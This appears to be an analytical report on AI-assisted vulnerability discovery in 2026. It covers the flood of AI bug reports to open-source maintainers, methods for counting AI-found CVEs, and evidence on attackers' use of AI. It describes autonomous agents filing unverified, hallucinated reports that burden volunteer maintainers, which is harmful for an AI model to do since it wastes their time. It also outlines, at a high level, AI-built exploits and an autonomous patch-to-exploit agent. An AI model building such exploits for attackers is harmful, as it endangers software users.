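Even an imperfect patch helps maintainers understand the problem. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer who posts as gregkh, complained in a post that his team was getting about one hallucinated report a week. In the same post, he praised the finders of a real bug, who had used an AI tool but checked the result and sent a patch.

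Stenberg wants each report to open with a short paragraph by a human explaining the flaw, because AI-written reports run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves. He argues that someone who can't write that paragraph doesn't yet understand the flaw well enough to report it. Senders also need to stay available for questions, but Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reported in March that many could not answer them. Some were using agents that searched projects and submitted reports on their own. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, and said some were now getting hundreds at once.

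### Thousands of findings, 99 reports

In November 2026 GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, published the results of a pilot in which they did most of this work before contacting maintainers. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, wrote that the pilot, Codename MDASH, turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 private reports for six projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, at most about 5% of the findings reached a maintainer as separate reports.

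A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), describes a trial by Microsoft and GitHub on AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned the code, and GitHub's security researchers removed duplicate findings. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked by hand that each remaining problem was real and worked out a fix. The checks took about two days per project.

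An ImageMagick maintainer said it had previously taken 30 minutes to an hour just to read and understand a security report. At 30 minutes each, 2,000 raw findings would have taken the six projects 1,000 hours. The 99 reports would take about 50 hours, probably less, since they came with verified advice on how to fix the problems.

By 15 November maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, but only 14 of the fixes had reached an official release. A Netty maintainer said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck, and that fixing them depended on maintainers' limited time.

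Microsoft announced a new version of its security model alongside the results, so it had a product to promote. It is also unclear how many of the discarded findings were false and how many were duplicates or too trivial to report. The pilot still gives a useful indication of how much filtering a model's raw output needs. Six projects are far easier to serve this way than the hundreds in Anthropic's programme.

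### Paying for triage

curl and PHP have taken opposite approaches to money. curl stopped paying people to report flaws, and PHP found money to pay people to handle them. In May 2026 The PHP Foundation used a grant from Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security, to create a team that helps PHP projects sort and disclose reports. The grant pays for one full-time post for six months, which went to Volker Dusch, and for some of the team's other work. The foundation hired Alexandre Daubois in July to help handle reports and Daniel Scherzer in September to make PHP's code more resistant to attack. It said that without its funding, several people could not have worked full time on the critical flaws in August.

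Larger sums have gone to new coalitions. Companies and foundations launched at least five between May and July 2026, by Poireault's count, including IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell and the Linux Foundation's Akrites. The US government also announced a programme, Gold Eagle, to coordinate reports and patches. Chainguard runs another of the five coalitions. Its security chief, Quincy Castro, said banks had approached the company because AI had found flaws they were "not equipped to fix".

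Some maintainers doubt that outside organisations can help much. The coordinator whose message Openwall archived argued that the people able to judge such reports already work on the projects and are too busy, and that projects needed more contributors, not "an outside consultant telling us what to fix and how". PHP's approach comes closer to meeting that objection because Dusch was already a PHP release manager. But a six-month grant doesn't guarantee that anyone will still be doing the work a year later.

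### Unpaid work and exposed users

Maintainers have good reason to feel that others get the publicity while they do the work. The finder gets a credit and perhaps a CVE number to mention in an advertisement or a job application. The project has to fix the vulnerability, often with volunteers, and security teams around the world then have to update their copies of the software after each CVE.

One dispute over a minor curl bug lasted more than four months. Triggering the bug required a web address with an extra dot at the front, which the internet's naming system does not allow. The curl project fixed the bug in December 2025 but declined to give it a CVE number because an attack was very unlikely. In February 2026, the reporter appealed to MITRE, which helps run the CVE Program. MITRE asked the project three times to explain its decision, then agreed with it in June.

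He also complains that AI tools try strange combinations of curl's many options and treat every unexpected result as a vulnerability. Often no real program uses those combinations, so fixing the problem protects nobody. FFmpeg's developers made a similar complaint about Big Sleep's report on a 1995 game format.

Finders reply that a flaw remains even if no one reports it, and that attackers can use the same models to find it. Stenberg agrees. When opponents of AI tell him to ignore the reports, he answers that doing so would betray curl's users, because the flaws are real no matter who or what found them.

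Some reports justify the effort, including those that finally made PHP's memory problem a priority. On 15 September, Luna Tong at Anthropic used the company's OSS Scanner service to find curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023. The flaw, a use-after-free, could let a malicious server run code on a machine uploading data to it. curl's team confirmed it within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks.

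That find also makes the July pause look riskier than it did at the time. A similar report at the start of July would have waited a month unless it came from a paying customer. Stenberg said he would be surprised if attackers had gained from the pause, but acknowledged that nobody could know yet.

Maintainers and finders agree more than their public arguments suggest, since few maintainers want finders to withhold real flaws. They disagree mainly about how much work a finder should do before and after sending a report. A reproducer and a decent patch help a lot, but maintainers still have work to do. Many of the findings that curl received from Anthropic's scanner in November came with proposed patches, but about two weeks later, 11 of the bugs were still unfixed.

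## How many published vulnerabilities were found with AI

By October 2026, AI had played some part in every recent security report to curl. The CVE catalogue can't provide an equivalent figure for all software because it doesn't reliably record how people found each flaw. Outside counts differ widely. Trackers had traced about 1,000 CVEs to AI by July 2026, while the number of CVEs published in the first 11 months of the year was roughly 50,000 above the earlier trend.

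### Credits in CVE entries

A CVE entry must list the affected products and versions and a public reference, but much of the other data in the CVE Program's format is optional, including the credits. According to lmodel's *Enum*, a guide to the format, a credit can have a type such as "finder", "reporter" or "tool". An issuer could therefore name an AI system as a tool but doesn't have to.

Many issuers leave out credits. In *Reporter attribution is absent from GitHub's machine-readable vulnerability records*, Syed (2026) checked all 4,889 CVE entries from a two-week period and found credits in 46.9%. GitHub, Microsoft and the Linux kernel project published 29% of the entries and included credits in none of them. GitHub collects credits and shows them on its own advisory pages, but does not copy them into the CVE entry. The National Vulnerability Database has no field for credits, so it omits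 even those that issuers supply.

In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) filled many of these gaps with acknowledgements from vendors' advisories, disclosure programmes and open-source projects. With these additions, 73% of CVEs since January 2024 had a known finder. The acknowledgements provided much less information about how the vulnerabilities were found, since only 14 of the 41,299 finders in the database are AI systems.

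Finders also have reasons to exaggerate or hide their use of AI. A company that sells an AI scanner wants the publicity, while a freelance researcher may worry that maintainers will dismiss the report as slop. Even honest finders have no agreed threshold for how much AI use counts. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) quotes Naveen Sunkavally, who found a flaw in the messaging software Apache ActiveMQ, describing the work as "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human". Someone who used Claude only to tidy up a report could also truthfully say that AI had helped.

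### One set of flaws, three totals

There are three practical ways to count vulnerabilities found with AI: search for credits that mention AI, use the totals that finders publish, or measure how far the number of CVEs has risen above its earlier trend. These methods can give very different counts for the same flaws.

Suppose the makers of the photo viewer normally publish 10 CVEs a month. One month, their staff and outside researchers find 100 real flaws with AI, and people working without AI find another 14.

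| Flaws | Number | CVEs | CVEs that credit AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff with AI, unreleased code | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Staff with AI, released code | 60 | 3 | 0 |
| Outsiders with AI | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| People without AI | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Total | 114 | 37 | 8 |

The staff give no CVE numbers to the flaws in unreleased code and group the other 60 under three CVE numbers, as Mozilla does with flaws it finds internally. The outsiders get a separate number for each flaw they find, but only eight of those entries mention AI.

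A search for credits gives 8. The finders' own totals add up to 100. The excess over the usual 10 CVEs is 27.

The correct answer is 100 if we count flaws, or 23 if we count CVEs. The search for credits misses 15 of the 23 CVEs. The finders' total is right only because the example assumes every claim is accurate and nobody found the same flaw twice. The excess is close to 23, but it includes four extra flaws that people found without AI.

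Mozilla grouped the 271 Mythos finds in Firefox 150 under three shared CVEs. Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm, Detailed* (2026) lists 40 CVEs for the release, three of which credit Anthropic. Those three each cover an individual flaw and are separate from the shared CVEs, so a search for credits may have missed all 271.

### Searching for credits

In April 2026 VulnCheck searched every CVE record for the word "Anthropic" and read each of the 75 results. In 35, the flaw was in Anthropic's own tools or in software that connects to them. The other 40 credited Anthropic's researchers or their collaborators, and only one of those was explicitly tied to Project Glasswing.

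Most of the 40 credits named people "using Claude", but one, for a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL, read only "Nicholas Carlini from Anthropic". Including it means assuming that he used Claude, which is likely but not certain. The search also misses any credit that an issuer left out. It would probably miss a flaw like the one Heelan found with o3, because the Linux kernel project rarely or never fills in the credit field.

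VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) combined the company's Anthropic list with a dataset from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative and counted 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery. That equals about 3% of the CVEs published in the first half of 2026, although some of the 1,061 may be older. According to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), VulnCheck's count for Anthropic alone had reached 442 by 9 November, or less than half a percent of the year's CVEs.

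This method lets anyone check the entries one by one. It gives a fairly safe minimum, but it favours companies that advertise their use of AI and issuers that publish credits. Some datasets are narrower still, such as *HoF-Bench* (2026), a public test set for AI scanners that contains only CVEs found by AISLE. Its documentation warns readers to treat it as vendor-built.

### Adding up finders' totals

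Finders know how they found each flaw and can count flaws that never received a CVE, but they don't all count the same thing. In June 2026, AISLE listed 231 assigned CVEs in 57 projects. Trail of Bits counts 2,036 "potential bugs" from an initiative covering 70 codebases, but that total includes reports closed during triage, and only 466 fixes have been merged.

Adding these totals would also count some flaws twice. For example, the OpenSSL project credited both AISLE and Anthropic with finding CVE-2026-28386. Even one company's figures can overlap, since a single flaw on Anthropic's dashboard can have both a CVE and a GitHub advisory.

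VulnCheck's figure of 442 is nearly twice Anthropic's figure of 230 CVEs from a week earlier. Differences in scope may explain part of the gap, since VulnCheck's April list included flaws that Calif had found in collaboration with Anthropic. Anthropic's own records also differed when Garrity compared them in September, with 82 CVEs in the main ledger and 70 in the separate CVE ledger.

Sonatype, which sells tools for managing open-source software, tried to measure the gap between claims and public evidence. By 22 April it had found 60 to 65 CVEs explicitly and publicly attributed to AI, compared with more than 3,200 flaws that finders had claimed but not yet disclosed. Anthropic had claimed about 3,000 of the undisclosed flaws.

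The contrast is real, but Sonatype probably overstated it. Sonatype counted about 150 of AISLE's claimed finds as undisclosed, although AISLE had described its total of more than 180 as CVEs. Many of those 150 were probably already public but not listed by Sonatype.

Sonatype also predicted that the public count would pass 3,500 by 5 September, when the last disclosure deadlines for Anthropic's first reports would expire. It called this a minimum and wrote that if the count fell short, "the claim was inflated". Two months after that date, VulnCheck could attribute only 442 CVEs to Anthropic.

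That shortfall does not show that Anthropic invented flaws. Sonatype's forecast treated thousands of findings as though Anthropic had reported them all in April, but each flaw's deadline starts only when the maintainer receives a report. The forecast also assumed that each flaw would get a CVE, but most of those Anthropic had reported by November had no public identifier.

### Measuring the rise above the trend

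Counting the excess includes every published CVE, whoever found the flaw, so missing credits don't affect the count. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, applied a version of this method to 21 large software makers and open-source projects. In June 2026, those makers and projects published more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity CVEs as in any month before Anthropic announced Mythos.

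Epoch AI (2026) has since updated those figures, counting about 1,550 such CVEs in June and 2,500 in July. Severity ratings can change after publication, and revisions raised the earlier monthly record from about 440 to 490. June's total was therefore just over three times the earlier record, a smaller multiple than before the revisions, and July's was about five times the record.

The total across all issuers also rose. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) lists 106,057 CVEs from January to November 2026, compared with 42,369 in the same months of 2025. The annual total grew by about 40% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. If it had grown by another 20% in 2026, the first 11 months would have had about 50,800 CVEs, leaving an excess of 55,200. With 40% growth, the excess would be 46,700. The two estimates differ by more than 8,000 CVEs, several times the number that trackers have traced to AI.

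The rise exceeded even a forecast that allowed for AI. Earlier in the year FIRST, an international association of security response teams, raised its 2026 forecast to about 66,000 CVEs, mainly because of AI tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). The total passed that figure in September.

Counting only serious flaws removes some trivial reports but adds another source of error, the severity ratings. Issuers rated 41% of CVEs high or critical in 2025 and more than half in August 2026. AI may be finding more dangerous flaws, or issuers may be accepting inflated ratings. At a forum in July, an Nvidia researcher warned that AI-assisted reports can overstate severity, according to notes from the CVE Program (2026).

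The excess can also undercount AI finds. If a researcher uses AI to find ten flaws that they would have found by hand in the same time, the total does not rise.

### How much of the rise is due to AI

VulnCheck's Josh Bressers believes AI drives "a majority of what we're seeing", KIberblick reports. The timing supports this. In January 2026 the number of CVEs was within 1% of the figure a year earlier, but by August it was 3.5 times as high. The growing share of AI-assisted reports in Wordfence's bounty programme also supports his view.

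The increase is spread across many reporters. GitHub's CVE output rose 476% in the first months of 2026, and the company told Garrity that no single reporter accounted for more than about 3% of its volume. Garrity thought wider access to capable AI models was the most likely explanation but warned that the link was not proven for every supplier.

Other changes were also pushing the numbers up. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) lists issuers clearing their backlogs, more use of GitHub's advisories and more software. The number of issuers has also grown. Anthropic became one in July, though only for software it develops, maintains or distributes (Forkast, 2026).

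CVE totals also depend on the rules for assigning numbers. The Linux kernel project became an issuer in February 2024 and began giving CVE numbers to thousands of bug fixes, which raised the totals for 2024 and 2025. That change can't explain a surge two years later and, if anything, makes the excess for 2026 look smaller by raising the baseline. Duplicate reports are a smaller problem in CVE totals than in finders' totals because issuers can reject a duplicate CVE, but some may go unnoticed.

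Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* is the most sceptical analysis. The company, which models security data, found that CVE growth had already accelerated in October 2022, before AI tools could have had much effect. Only 24 of the 100 most prolific CVE issuers had accelerated in the 18 months before the analysis. The company also criticised others for choosing a group of issuers, adding up their figures and declaring an AI spike.

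These are good reasons not to credit AI with all of the growth. But a minority of issuers can still produce most of an increase if one of them is as large as GitHub, which Empirical Security named among the issuers whose numbers had recently risen sharply. The selection of issuers can't explain the surge either, because the surge also appears in the totals for all issuers. Backlogs and new issuers may account for thousands of CVEs, but they seem unlikely to have nearly quadrupled the monthly total between February and November.

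Epoch AI acknowledges that people may also have searched harder because AI made the subject fashionable. Some researchers also changed targets. Mosk found that those who had previously worked only on the code of firms with early access to Mythos reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. Part of the rise at those other companies may therefore come from researchers moving their existing work there.

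Mosk's study has the best comparison group. It compared 13 organisations that received Mythos early with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude from access. The organisations with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms. The two groups follow different disclosure rules, but Mosk found no sign that those rules had changed around the launch. The Chinese firms had their own AI models, so the result measures the effect of having Mythos rather than the effect of using any AI.

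Even so, Mythos can explain only part of the overall rise. In Mosk's data, CVEs affecting the 13 organisations rose from about 340 a month before April 2026 to about 1,700 a month from April to October. This rise is roughly a fifth of the increase across all software. The full effect of Mythos was probably larger, because another 150 or so organisations received the model in June and Anthropic was searching open-source code itself. But if AI is behind most of the remaining increase, people using models that anyone could buy or download probably did much of the work.

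## What the public record leaves out

Any count of AI finds covers only flaws that somebody disclosed. Companies and researchers who find flaws with AI usually want people to know, because a find can advertise a product, earn a bounty or make a reputation. Criminals, spyware sellers and intelligence services want to keep their finds secret, because a flaw loses most of its value to them once the software's maker learns of it and releases a patch. Defenders therefore publish their finds when they are ready, while an attacker's find usually becomes public only if somebody catches the attacker. The public record would contain more finds by defenders even if both sides were finding equal numbers of flaws.

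### Missing failures and missing finds

Defenders also leave out a lot, including their failures. Heelan published his failed runs and DARPA's organisers recorded every team's submissions, but few others have done anything similar. If 200 beginners had tried what Otto did with a WordPress plugin and ten had succeeded, readers might have seen ten articles about the successes and nothing about the other 190 attempts.

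Finders also discard false positives before publishing. This spares maintainers a lot of work, but it makes the AI look more accurate than it was and hides the work of the people who sorted the findings. Readers know that Microsoft and GitHub cut thousands of raw findings down to 99 reports only because the companies chose to mention it.

The choice of targets can also make AI look better at finding dangerous flaws than it is. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a September analysis by Google's threat analysts. Half of the flaws they identified as probably AI-discovered could lead to remote code execution, compared with 26% of other CVEs. Google attributed much of the difference to researchers' tendency to point their agents at critical systems.

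The public record also leaves out real successes. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing them, and companies that search their own closed software may never mention what they find. Private bounty programmes require secrecy, and many of the flaws Anthropic has reported are still under embargo.

Finders may also not disclose that they used AI. VulnCheck noticed a 563% increase in Chrome CVEs and suspected that Google had used some combination of Mythos and its own models, but could not confirm which tools were responsible.

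| What is missing | Effect on how AI looks |
|---|---|
| Failed searches | Better, because the success rate seems higher |
| False positives discarded before publication | Better, because the AI seems more accurate and more independent |
| Flaws fixed without an announcement | Worse, because real finds go uncounted |
| Flaws in closed software and private bounty programmes | Mostly worse, although failures there are hidden too |
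| AI use that finders do not mention | Worse, because people get all the credit |
| Attackers' finds | Less capable, but also less dangerous |

Unpublished failures mainly distort rates, such as the share of searches that succeed, while unpublished finds mainly distort totals, so these errors do not cancel out. AI may well have found far more flaws than the record contains and also failed far more often than the record shows.

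### The zero-day exploit in Google's May 2026 report

On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a zero-day exploit that the group believed criminals had developed with AI, the first such case it had identified. The exploit was a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication (an extra login step, such as entering a code from a phone) in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. Several criminals had planned to use it against many targets at once.

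An attacker still needed a valid username and password. The flaw was a logic error. The developer had written an exception into the code that trusted something it should have checked. A hypothetical program with this kind of flaw might skip the second login step for any request labelled as coming from the office, without checking the label.

Google had "high confidence" that the criminals had used a model to help both find the flaw and write the exploit. It based this judgement on the script itself, which had many explanatory comments, detailed help menus, a neat textbook-style layout and a CVSS score that Google described as hallucinated.

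The evidence that AI wrote the script is much stronger than the evidence that AI found the flaw. A criminal who had spotted the flaw by hand, or bought it from someone else, could have asked a model to write the script, and the result would have contained the same tutorial-style comments. Google's main argument that AI found the flaw is that language models are good at detecting contradictions of this kind, while fuzzers and static analysis tools are not. That makes it plausible that AI found it, but human reviewers find logic flaws too.

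Google did not name the tool, the criminals or the AI model, though it did not believe they had used its own model, Gemini. Withholding the tool's name may protect users who have not updated, but it prevents outsiders from examining the flaw or asking the maintainers about it. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) called the incident the first confirmed case, whereas Google said only "we believe".

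It is also unclear how close the criminals came to succeeding. Google told the tool's developers about the flaw and said that discovering the plan "may have prevented" the attack. SiliconANGLE reported that errors in the criminals' implementation had probably interfered with the attack. As with the SQLite flaw CVE-2025-6965, Google's account is the only public evidence of what the attackers intended, but this time the company gave reasons for its conclusion about AI.

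The same report describes searches by groups linked to China and North Korea. One group told Gemini to act as a security expert and look for flaws in router software. Another, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known CVEs and test exploits for them. Some attackers experimented with an add-on for Claude that contained lessons from more than 85,000 old vulnerabilities, much as Calif had given Claude a catalogue of past PHP bugs.

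These examples show that attackers were searching for flaws, but Google did not connect any of them to a specific new flaw. Google could see the prompts because it can monitor how people use Gemini, but nobody outside an attacking group can monitor a model that the group runs on its own computers.

### Later attacks with AI

Google's next important case involved n-days, which are flaws that developers have already patched. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes exploit_agent, a system that Google's analysts reported in November. The system compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, worked out what the patch had fixed, then wrote and ran an exploit, all without human involvement. Two months earlier, Google had said it had not seen a fully autonomous attack of this kind.

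The system had to find the flaws, but the patches gave it a very strong hint. Google learned about the system because its operator had left a server containing victims' data exposed to the internet. A more careful operator with the same software might still be unknown.

Google also suggested that attackers might prefer n-days because a patch gives a model a limited amount of code to examine, whereas a search for a zero-day may cover a whole program and find nothing. If Google is right, the small number of zero-days publicly linked to attackers' use of AI may partly reflect what takes attackers the least effort, so it is weak evidence of what they could find if they tried.

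Attacks on PaperCut's printer management software show how hard it is to establish AI's role. *PaperCut Releases Emergency Patch for Exploited Zero-Day* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 28 August that attackers were already exploiting the software. They had combined two flaws, according to Riley, and researchers then used language models to write working exploits within a day of the disclosure. A second wave began four days after the disclosure and probably also relied on AI-written exploits. *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) reported that AI agents had broken into 440 servers in 48 countries, some of them in under 30 seconds.

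AI helped attackers exploit PaperCut's flaws after the flaws became public. The evidence does not establish how the original attackers learned of them. They could have used AI, read the code themselves or bought the information.

Flaws that defenders find with AI can also help attackers. An AI agent from Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software, CVE-2026-1731, without human help. Within four days of the flaw's disclosure, one group of attackers was exploiting it, and within a week five more were doing so. The discovery would count as a success for defenders in a tally of discoveries, but it did little to protect customers who had not installed the patch in time.

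The known cases probably overrepresent attackers who are easy to detect. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, quotes Google's view that current attack systems "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to detect. Google expects them to become stealthier. Attackers also have failures that nobody counts. After the October patches for PHP, defenders had to deal with a flood of AI-written exploits that did not work, despite claims that they did.

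### What a public ratio can reveal

A simple model shows how far the record could mislead. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose defenders find 1,000 flaws with AI in a year and publish 80% of them, or 800. During the same year, the public learns of 10 flaws that attackers found with AI. The public ratio is therefore 80 to 1 in the defenders' favour. If *p* is the share of defenders' finds that become public and *q* is the share of attackers' finds that do, then:

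true ratio = public ratio × *q* / *p*

Defenders may know *p* fairly well. Nobody knows *q*, and the answer depends on it almost entirely.

| Assumed share of attackers' finds that become public (*q*) | Attackers' true total | True ratio, defenders to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 to 1 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1 to 10 |

The public sees 800 finds by defenders and 10 by attackers in every row. Depending on *q*, defenders may be far ahead of attackers, level with them or far behind. More public cases would not show which is true, because the record contains only the attackers' finds that came to light. Finding out would require separate evidence of how many stay hidden.

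Trends are somewhat more informative. If *q* stays the same and the attackers' public count rises from 10 to 20, their true total has probably roughly doubled. But *q* will probably change too, rising when investigators look harder for signs of AI and falling when attackers become stealthier.

The estimate is even less certain when few cases are public. If *q*, the share of finds that become public, were 1% and only one case were public, the best guess would be 100 finds in total, including the public one, but chance alone could account for any total from about 3 to 560.

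The model also treats all flaws as equally useful, though an attacker might value one flaw in a company's remote-access software more than 100 in obscure file formats. And when attackers and defenders find the same flaw, the defenders' patch stops attackers from using it on computers that install the update.

### Do defenders have the advantage?

Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck attributed to AI-assisted discovery. That is 1.3%, about the same as for vulnerabilities in general. VulnCheck's Garrity concluded that frontier AI was "more likely to give cyber defenders an advantage in strengthening software" than to help attackers find flaws before the software's makers did.

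The 1.3% is useful evidence against the fear that attackers would exploit AI-discovered flaws in large numbers as soon as defenders published them. It can't measure whether attackers or defenders find more flaws with AI, because a flaw that attackers found with AI and kept secret would be missing from both the 14 and the 1,061.

Garrity's timing figures are more relevant. Of the flaws VulnCheck added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, 23% showed signs of exploitation on or before the day their CVE was published, down from 29% in 2025. That share would probably have risen if AI had been helping attackers get ahead of software makers on a large scale. But the figures end in June, and investigators may not discover some of that period's attacks for months or years.

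Google's counts cover two more months. According to Mascellino, attackers exploited an average of eight zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 a month in the first eight months of 2026. August had 22, so the average for January to July was only between nine and ten. August could be the start of a rise or just an unusual month. The monthly average for exploited n-days grew much faster, from about 2.5 to seven, which fits Google's argument that attackers are using AI mainly to study patches.

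These counts are probably the best indirect evidence of AI use available, because investigators can include a zero-day without knowing how the attacker found it. However, they over-represent attacks that are easy to notice. A criminal group that attacks thousands of servers will probably attract attention within days, whereas an intelligence service that uses a flaw against five people may never be noticed. Attackers can also save the flaws they find for later.

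So the evidence supports a narrower claim than Garrity's: AI had not caused a visible surge in zero-day attacks by July 2026. Google's analysts were more cautious about their own data, calling the exploitation of AI-discovered flaws an early indicator rather than an established trend and saying that public data undercount such flaws.

Different teams have independently found the same flaws, which is another reason to suspect that attackers have found some and kept them secret. AISLE and Anthropic found the same OpenSSL flaw, and Calif and OpenAI reported the same root cause in PHP on the same day. A search may need very little information to succeed. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes Madhavapeddy, who used AI agents to find an unpatched flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about".

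Attackers can use many of the same models. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) reported in October that XBOW had used a public OpenAI model to build an exploit from three Chrome bugs in six days. If several defenders with public tools keep finding the same flaws, some attackers have probably found them too. Someone tried to exploit the PHP flaws before the patch, though perhaps after a tip-off.

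But rediscovery also makes defenders' searches more valuable. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, each patch is more likely to remove one that attackers already have. The benefit depends on how quickly maintainers can fix what defenders find, and most of the flaws Anthropic has reported still have no known fix. Until maintainers fix a flaw, attackers who have also found it may be able to use it as a zero-day.

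Forensic traces, such as the comments in the script from Google's May report, are the most direct evidence that attackers use AI. But a criminal can delete such comments in seconds or ask the model to leave them out, so investigators will miss careful users. They may also give AI too much credit when someone finds a flaw by hand and uses a model only to write the script. Once attackers use AI as routinely as the people who send reports to curl, signs of AI in a script will be almost useless for working out how its author found the flaw.
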